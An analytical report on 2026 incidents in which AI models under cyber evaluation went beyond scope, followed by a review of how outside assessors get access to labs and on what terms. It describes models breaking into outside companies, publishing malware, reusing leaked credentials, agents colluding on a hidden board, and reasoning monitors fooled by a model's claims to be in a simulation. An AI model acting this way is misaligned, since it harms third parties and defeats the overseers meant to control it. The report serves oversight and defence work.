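The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on July 25 so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the models could use the open internet.

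AISI counted 19 events in which a model went beyond the test. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two and another lab's models for the rest. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in public view, and signed up for accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up didn't work and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

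AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's three months or more compares poorly, because its test forbade internet access and was therefore easier to monitor than AISI's, which allowed it. In early August AISI published a technical report with the names of the models, the number of events and the times of detection. AISI says it found no harm and promised an independent review.

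### Misconfiguration, escape and exceeding scope

Newspapers called nearly all of these cases escapes. Axios corrected its story on Anthropic to say that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not escaped. In an escape, a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach something the sandbox should have blocked. In a misconfiguration, someone has left access open by mistake. Both terms describe how a model got out, while "exceeding scope" describes what it did, which can happen inside the sandbox too.

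| Case | How the model reached the internet | What it did beyond the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Escape through an unknown software flaw | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Misconfiguration | Took over an outsider's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Broke into a company with the target's name |
| Claude Mythos 5, Irregular test | Misconfiguration | Published malware and entered a security company's database |
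| Anthropic research model | Misconfiguration | Broke into one company, then stopped |
| OpenAI model, Irregular test | Misconfiguration | Broke into a website with the target's name |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration | Broke into a company and reportedly changed its systems |
| Gemini | Misconfiguration | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, AISI test | The tester allowed it | Used outside accounts and services without permission |

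Mythos 5 is a borderline case in the Irregular test because it reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. Anthropic counts this as misconfiguration. That seems fair, since the task was to find and use credentials, and nobody should have left credentials there that worked on the real internet.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have given permission to attack another company, and a human tester who found the target's name on a live website would have phoned the client. Both points count against the argument that Opus 4.7 stayed within its scope because its prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag.

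The three failures have different remedies. A tester can fix a misconfiguration by checking the network more carefully, while preventing escapes requires a stronger sandbox. AISI needed clearer instructions, models that follow them, and somebody watching, so neither of the other remedies would have helped it.

### Lab, contractor or both

Labs hired Irregular as a specialist to build a sealed test and had some right to expect one, but Irregular left the connection open and chose a name that belonged to someone else. A Meta spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026). Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring the logs was essentially Irregular's job, and that it should have solved this problem before selling the service.

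The labs had made the models dangerous to test by removing the filters. Anthropic wrote the prompt falsely stating that there was no internet access, and it had transcripts it could have read sooner. On August 31 it admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta, dated August 7, also focuses on the lab, with questions about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards.

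The opening was mainly Irregular's fault, but the labs were mainly at fault for having no other safeguard in place when it appeared. A lab can hire someone to build a test, but it still has to decide whether it is safe to put an unfiltered model into it. Anthropic comes close to this view when it says that many factors contributed but that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a decent promise, though it leaves open what Irregular should have done.

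Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has pressed Anthropic for the missing facts. He wrote on August 10, received a reply on August 24, and complained on September 2 that it left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. Casar (2026) listed several of them:

- How many times in the past year had a model inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised container, and whom did the company tell?
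- Which internal systems could a compromised model reach?
- Had anyone warned the company of such an incident?
- Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular see odd activity, such as unexpected outgoing traffic, before July 23?
- Did anyone keep the network logs, and whose job was it to read them?

The questions about traffic and logs matter most for dividing the blame. If Irregular kept logs that showed the traffic and nobody read them, its failure was much worse than one wrong setting. If the two companies never agreed who would read the logs, they share that failure.

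Casar also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and set a deadline of September 15 for full answers. He wanted Anthropic to hold back comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished its review. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later, in its September 9 assessment. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of the experiments he had asked about.

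### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. On August 31 it said the evaluations had resumed under new rules. It had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept these rules, and it says it follows them itself.

By default, the sandbox must have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the interface that runs the model, with the access keys kept elsewhere, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. This rule addresses the failure behind all the Irregular cases. A quick check might still have missed the route Mythos 5 took. That connection opened only with credentials hidden elsewhere in the exercise, so a tester who just tried to load a website from the starting machine would not have found it. To find such routes, testers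 have to try to connect from every machine, with every credential the model could find.

Testers should also have the model attack the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first inspects the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a response to OpenAI's escape in July and would have made little difference at Irregular. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants this test to run long enough to reveal occasional escapes.

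Before a run, the tester should confirm that the challenge is solvable, because Opus 4.7 and the research model both looked elsewhere after they failed to reach their targets. This check would not have helped with Opus 4.6, which broke its own target partway through. A working way to quit might have helped, since the model tried to quit eight times.

The prompt must say which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open, whereas the prompts in the Irregular tests became false. The rule would also close the gap in AISI's prompt. Anthropic's experiments suggest that instructions alone won't be enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but 40 percent of the time when it took three more turns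 between the reminder and the step. These reminders came in the middle of an attack, so a limit set at the start may work better. But it could also lose its effect during a long run, and some runs in these incidents lasted more than 30 hours.

For this reason the rule on monitoring may matter most. A monitor given the test's scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, end any run that breaks the rules, and alert a person. This addresses the failure to notice the breaches for months. Watching the reasoning alone would be a mistake, because Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's claims to be in a simulation were convincing. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

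The rules allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, if Anthropic and the tester conclude that they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope. The rules mostly leave the checking to the tester. If asked in June, Irregular would presumably have promised in good faith that its sandbox was sealed, so a lab should ask to see the results of the network check for each evaluation.

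### METR's review

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is reviewing Anthropic's four incidents. METR and Anthropic were in talks by July 30, and by September 9 they had signed an eight-week agreement with an option to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR also tests AI agents itself, and on August 31 METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

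If the eight weeks began on September 9, they ended on November 4. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the hacking incidents. It has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic, neither of which is the review of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), released on October 20, is a fairly light assessment that relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that study as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

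## The access outsiders need and the risk it creates

In Irregular's misconfigured tests, the models being tested caused the damage. Outsiders also create a more ordinary risk, because a lab gives them accounts, documents and sometimes an unreleased model, and somebody could steal or misuse any of these.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describe a stalemate. Labs restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information to do the job properly. The labs' side of the argument goes like this:

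1. A deep assessment needs deep access.
2. An attacker can use every new access point.
3. So an assessment can weaken the security it checks.

The conclusion, as worded, is modest and hard to deny. To justify keeping outsiders out, a lab would also have to show that the added risk exceeds the value of what they would find.

### What each kind of access is for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access by how far they can see into the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

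With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Before a release, the evaluator may also get a version without trained refusals or filters, and the model's raw chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds all the internal calculations and the filters. Evaluators can use many white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers, so they don't necessarily need a copy of the weights.

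Charnock and colleagues wrote for people who test what a model can do. Someone checking a lab's security needs other things, such as network diagrams, access lists, logs and the code of the systems that protect the weights. Hurel and colleagues cover some of this under computing infrastructure, but neither paper lists source code separately, so the table adds an entry for it.

| Access | What an assessor can find with it | What its loss could cost |
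|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Jailbreaks and flaws within any customer's reach | Almost nothing, since anyone can sign up |
| Black-box, before release | Dangerous abilities, and how much the filters hide | Use of an unreleased model, perhaps without refusals, until the lab closes the account |
| Grey-box | Abilities that prompting alone misses | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways round its filters |
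| White-box, through an interface | Hidden behaviour and backdoors | More of the design, and possibly some of the weights |
| Internal documents | Whether the lab's public claims match its own results | Research methods, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Source code and network settings | Routes to the weights, and controls that exist only on paper | A map for a later break-in |
| A copy of the weights | Anything about the model, at the assessor's own pace | The model, permanently |

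Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for models so much more capable that the decision to release them depends on the results.

The length of evaluators' access matters as much as its depth. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run their existing tests and find obvious problems, but they may not have time to repeat failed tests and can't build new ones.

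Whether an assessment needs deep access depends on the question. An evaluator can show that a model is able to write working malware by getting it to do so through an ordinary interface. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, and the evaluator may need grey-box or white-box access to find out why it failed. A security tester checking whether researchers can copy the weights needs a researcher's account and a dummy file, which is deep access to the network but none to the model. Very few questions require the assessor to take away a copy of anything valuable.

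### The contractor's route to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, so that they could fix their software first. On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the group met in a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models.

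According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, and the group supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. This is decent evidence that somebody had access. The same person said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity, which is much harder for a reporter to check.

How the group got in is less certain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models. A correct address shouldn't be enough if the server checks who is connecting, so the group presumably relied mainly on the contractor's access.

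Anthropic said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The statements these outlets quote do not mention Mercor.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the incident further back. A hacking group called Lapsus$ got into Mercor through a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. The article also connects LiteLLM's compromise to false credentials from Delve, a compliance start-up. The causal links get weaker the further back the article goes. A worthless certificate may lead customers to trust a supplier too much,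 but it doesn't put malware into the supplier's code. The article also states as fact that the Mercor breach caused Anthropic's, which is more than Anthropic has confirmed.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April, an outside tip led the company to a few workers at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filter blocking biological-weapons requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody took weights or customer data.

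The Next Web's account matches Bloomberg's on the month, the model and the vendor's part. But one account describes guessing a location and the other describes exploiting a flaw to get a key, and The Next Web doesn't say that they concern the same incident. Nobody has publicly established whether the group needed the Mercor data, or whether anyone else found the same way in. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had, but that is a guess. He made a sounder argument that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to the model.

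So outsiders' access attracts attackers, and in this case the lab heard about it from somebody else. But as far as anyone has reported, none of the people involved was assessing Anthropic's security. They could use a model but didn't get a copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of that traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even attackers in the lower class it defines.

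This happened because one setting, intended for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

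That is probably right, but the check could have missed an attacker. According to the same report, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. A careful attacker's transcripts would then be among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. If three of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of 30 had about a 22 percent chance of including at least one. Anthropic says the conversations on these platforms were mostly short, so reading the other 348 shouldn't have taken long.

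Anthropic had published its February risk report while the gap was still open, and the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

An outsider could have found this gap with the lowest level of access in the table. An assessor with an ordinary contractor's account could have sent a message that the filter should block, received an answer, and asked for the log entry, which didn't exist. This test requires no access to weights or source code, but the assessor has to think of checking the feedback platforms. It is also harder for a lab to justify refusing five assessors an unfiltered model on security grounds after giving one to 50,000 contractors.

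### How much risk an assessor adds

If each account has an independent 1 percent chance per year of being taken over, a lab with 20 accounts that can reach the weights has about an 18 percent chance of at least one takeover in a year. Giving five outside assessors the same access for the whole year raises that to 22 percent. At a lab with 100 such accounts, the same five assessors raise it only from 63 to 65 percent. The argument against giving outsiders access is therefore strongest at labs that have already sharply restricted their own staff's access, and weak at labs with hundreds of such accounts.

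Few reviews last a year, though. If the 20-account lab closes the five accounts after four weeks, its risk rises only from about 18.2 to 18.5 percent. The lab ends up safer than it started if the assessors persuade it to close even one other account for the rest of the year.

An assessor's account may be more dangerous than an employee's. A small non-profit has fewer security staff than a lab. A firm that works for several labs holds material from each, so a state has good reason to attack it. Charnock and colleagues add that such a firm could unintentionally carry know-how from one lab to another. The finished report is also a target, because it lists the lab's weaknesses in one place.

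The closest thing to a disaster on record is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure. The researchers could have done a good part of their work through an interface, which would have left them no file to leak. A lab can reasonably conclude from this that it shouldn't hand out copies, but not that it should keep assessors outside.

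### Laptops, reading rooms and expiring accounts

The simplest precaution is to make assessors work on the lab's laptops. The lab controls what runs on them, and a thief who breaks into an assessor's usual machine won't find the lab's files there. But assessors often depend on tools they have written, and getting approval to install those on a locked-down laptop can take days. The lab can also see which files they open and in what order, so its managers may know what the report will criticise before the assessors write it. Employees would be unwise to send complaints to that laptop, so assessors need a separate channel for receiving complaints, as well as somewhere to keep notes that the lab can't read.

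A secure reading room is a supervised room on the lab's premises where assessors read documents they may not copy or take away. Inspectors in other industries use such rooms routinely, often with an escort. The rooms protect long documents well but do less to protect a short, valuable idea, because a reader can remember it.

The main drawback is that reading is slow. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour for six hours a day gets through 1,800 pages in two working weeks. A lab has far more than that, so somebody must choose the pages. If the lab chooses, the assessor sees the lab's version of events. Letting assessors choose from a searchable index of everything would mostly solve this, although the index itself would reveal some information. Assessors also can't show a puzzling passage to a colleague who isn't in the room.

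Time-limited accounts expire on an agreed date. They address a failure that Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, in which an outsider's access continues after the contract ends and an attacker finds it. These accounts are inexpensive, so labs have little excuse for not using them. The drawback is that security work runs late, and repairs come even later. An assessor whose account closed in June can't check in September whether the lab has fixed what she found, so the contract should provide a new account for the retest.

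Secure enclaves might one day make some of these restrictions unnecessary. They are protected areas of a computer where an assessor can run agreed tests without seeing or removing the underlying data. For now they require all parties to be online at once, and Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this kind still need to become more efficient on very large computations. All these measures also take up the time of the lab's staff, and those who know how to run them tend to be busy.

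### RUSI's framework

Hurel and colleagues try to match precautions to the kind of access. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier labs. Google supported the project, and the acknowledgements include Omer Nevo of Irregular, so parties with an interest in the result contributed to it.

The framework is a grid of access types against risks such as model theft, jailbreaks, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. A rating is "high" if the access would be the main means of the attack, "medium" if it would help noticeably, and "low" if it would contribute only indirectly. Permission to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous kind of access. Ordinary querying and access to evaluation results are rated lowest overall, though querying is rated high for jailbreaks. Infrastructure access, which a security assessor is most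 likely to need, is rated high for stolen credentials and lingering access, because intruders there are the hardest to detect and remove.

A second table lists the precautions. Before granting access, the lab checks the evaluator's security, and the two sides agree on how quickly to report a breach. During the work, evaluators use hardware security keys, get only the access the task needs, and let the lab log and review their sessions. Afterwards, the credentials expire automatically and the evaluators destroy the data. The lab alone is responsible for the technical measures, and it shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator.

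Some of this is expensive for the evaluator, and a small organisation may fail a security check that a large consultancy would pass. That could leave the work to the firms that would lose the most business by annoying a lab. Destroying the data means nobody can re-examine a disputed result a year later. Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and the blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

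The paper is a good starting list, but its inconsistencies and omissions show that it is still a draft. The summary lists six types of access, the text lists seven, and the grid has eight rows. The table of precautions has no row for tampering with a model, although the authors rate permission to change a model's internals as the greatest danger. They describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision by others. More seriously, they focus on people who attack or make mistakes and largely set aside models that misbehave. About two months after the paper was published, labs began disclosing that models under test had broken into other companies' systems.

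### The same review, remote and on site

Suppose a lab gives three assessors four weeks to find out whether one dishonest researcher could get an unreleased model out of the research cluster.

In the remote design, the lab gives the outside experts read-only accounts that expire after the fourth week, an online document store that blocks downloads, and video interviews with employees. The experts compare the list of people who can read the weights with the list of people who have done so. They check the firewall rules for destinations that nobody remembers approving, and look for backup servers missing from the inventory. If they get stuck on a chip's firmware, they can bring in a specialist from another country for an afternoon. They would probably find excessive permissions, contradictory rules and forgotten copies. But they see only the systems the lab has connected for them, and employees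 who speak on a recorded call with a manager present will describe the official procedure.

On site, the same three people get lab laptops, badges, a reading room and an ordinary researcher's account. They sit with the research teams and try to get a dummy weights file out of the lab, first over the network and then on a disk in a bag. In doing so, they could learn that one team keeps a second copy because the approved cluster is slow, that an approver approves every request before lunch, or that the guard lets people he recognises through unchecked. They could also time the security team's response. They would get through fewer documents and learn little about the lab's other buildings.

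The two designs also create different risks. Remote accounts give a thief anywhere in the world a login page to attack, while visitors overhear conversations and see whiteboards. A lab mainly worried about its model weights might therefore prefer assessors on site, and one mainly worried about its research ideas might prefer that they work remotely.

For many labs, the best plan is probably for assessors to work remotely for three weeks and use the results to decide where to spend a fourth week on site. The assessors should choose which teams to visit and give the lab as little notice as possible, because a team with a week's warning can delete its second copy.

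## Terms of engagement: advisers, investigators and embedded assessors

Assessors can choose which team to visit, or return later to check a repair, only if their contract allows it. Most contracts between labs and outside experts are private, but in November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Other assessors have disclosed parts of theirs.

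### What each clause decides

The scope is the question the assessor has to answer. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A good report on the tests wouldn't show whether the models actually deceive people. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work a methodology review, and notes that it can't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests. Transluce is less exposed to this problem because it may use some of its own tools and tests on the models.

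An access clause sets out what the assessor gets at the start and who decides on later requests. Transluce starts with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. A lab with this power can narrow an assessment by refusing requests one at a time, each for a plausible reason. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which is a decent safeguard when the assessor has no right to further access.

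The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, over Christmas and New Year. That is still longer than many testers get before a model's release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a week, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A fixed end date also helps the lab in any dispute, because Transluce would lose a third of its time if it spent two weeks arguing about access.

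Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI's usual practice is to pay assessors in funding or subsidised computing and never to tie payment to their results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. A payment clause should also cover what happens to the fee if assessors walk out, because people who would lose all of it by leaving will put up with worse conditions.

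OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs a check like this, but could also use it to keep out a critic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone may work for a competitor or former client.

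Confidentiality clauses limit whom an assessor may tell about her findings, and when. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, in a 2023 version, offers researchers legal protection if they keep any flaw they find secret until OpenAI authorises its release. OpenAI aims to do this within 90 days but sets no deadline, so a researcher whose report is not acted on has to stay silent or risk losing that protection. Anyone who comes across model weights must stop testing, delete any local copy and report it immediately.

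Whoever owns an assessor's findings and tests controls who can use them later. If the lab owns the tests an assessor has written, she can't run them at a rival lab. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the published terms don't cover who owns its notes and test results, although these will presumably be stored on OpenAI's devices.

OpenAI also has the right to redact Transluce's report before publication. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report.

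A separate restriction prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is probably the worst term in the agreement, because a lab's most capable models are often unreleased, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

Some testers leave publication to the lab. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It said it reports findings from such tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany a release, "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

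The last clause, a duty to report a danger, matters only in an emergency. If an assessor discovers that a model is inside another company's network, her contract should specify whom she must call, how long the lab has to act, and whether she may warn the victim if the lab doesn't act. Transluce can take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, and can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Its published terms don't mention warning a victim or a regulator.

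### Retained advisers

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that its new Safety and Security Committee would consult two former American officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce had directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency and was already advising OpenAI on security. Carlin had led the Justice Department's national security division. OpenAI did not announce how long they would serve, what they would see, what it would pay them or whether they could speak publicly about their advice.

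Advisers usually see less than other outsiders but talk to more powerful people. They mostly read what management has prepared, so they can spot a bad plan more easily than a false statement. Someone like Joyce can warn a board that a foreign intelligence service would get around an expensive new control, but he can't confirm that engineers have turned it on.

Their advice also matters only if the committee can act on it. Later in 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay a model's release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that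 nobody had resisted.

So the committee has real influence, but no public evidence links Joyce or Carlin to those delays. The 2024 announcement shows only that OpenAI intended to consult them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that the committee "may" oversee its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, so some of those decisions might not reach the committee.

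### Reviewing a lab's own report

A reviewer checks a document the lab has already written. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This kind of review is fairly cheap, and the reviewer doesn't need an account on the lab's systems.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that a redaction clause does not cover details a lab leaves out of its report in the first place. The review covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR writes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised for the public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right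 to leave out the details.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, according to the company's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, an investigator could only reconstruct the agents' actions from the records they had left.

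The investigators were two METR staff members and Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had described cheating, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

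Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,167 hours, so even if they had done nothing else, they could have read only roughly an eighth of them. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt complained afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

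Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that this was not exactly a complete study. The criticism is fair, and the investigators admitted most of the weaknesses themselves. The counts are probably sound, because an ordinary program can count messages. The explanation of why the agents attacked is more doubtful, because it depends on understanding long stretches of text that perhaps no person has read. Investigators also can't see anything the lab failed to record.

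On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, METR published an outline of what questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, what access it might need and how to share its findings. Labs would do better to sign terms like these before an incident, as companies often do with the firms that investigate ordinary hacks, because afterwards the lab has urgent repairs to make and a strong interest in what the investigators are allowed to publish.

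### The three-week visit to OpenAI

In a separate trial of embedded assessment, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Most of their 61-page report remains private.

The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its live safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

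The researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact it without letting them disclose the redactions independently. Hidden redactions are worse than visible ones because, when a summary doesn't mention a subject, readers can't tell whether the researchers found nothing or OpenAI removed what they found. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

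Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had similarly spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic divided its outside assessors into three tiers, which the German technology site appdated describes.

First-tier assessors carry out a narrowly defined review and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and is now assessing a section on biological and chemical dangers.

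Assessors in the second tier get more information and can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand only narrow redactions, such as removing dangerous instructions, and the assessor can publicly dispute them. Faculty, a consulting and analytics firm working with Accenture, is in the early stages of such an arrangement.

The third tier has similar publication rights, plus access close to an employee's. METR is the first organisation at this tier. Six of its staff get Anthropic hardware, desks in its offices and access to internal development systems. They don't get confidential customer data, legally protected business information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can request redactions if it gives reasons, but it can't veto what METR publishes about incidents or risks.

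The difference between the first and second tiers probably matters more to the public than the difference between the second and third. An assessor who needs permission to publish is useful mainly to the lab, even with excellent access. Outsiders cannot tell how many critical reports a lab has declined to approve, so a favourable report from the first tier is weaker evidence than the same report from the second.

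METR's access excludes customer data and model architecture, which also limits what it can conclude. It can't check for itself whether customers are misusing a model, or examine the kind of design that worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers. Reuters reported in October that labs feared assessors might take proprietary information to their rivals. According to appdated, Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI began negotiations by trying to keep strict control over which results became public. Anthropic gave up some of that control in its upper two tiers, but it still decides who gets into them.

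### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has the largest job. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers' intentions:

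- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. It will write one report on the first claim and another on the other three. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

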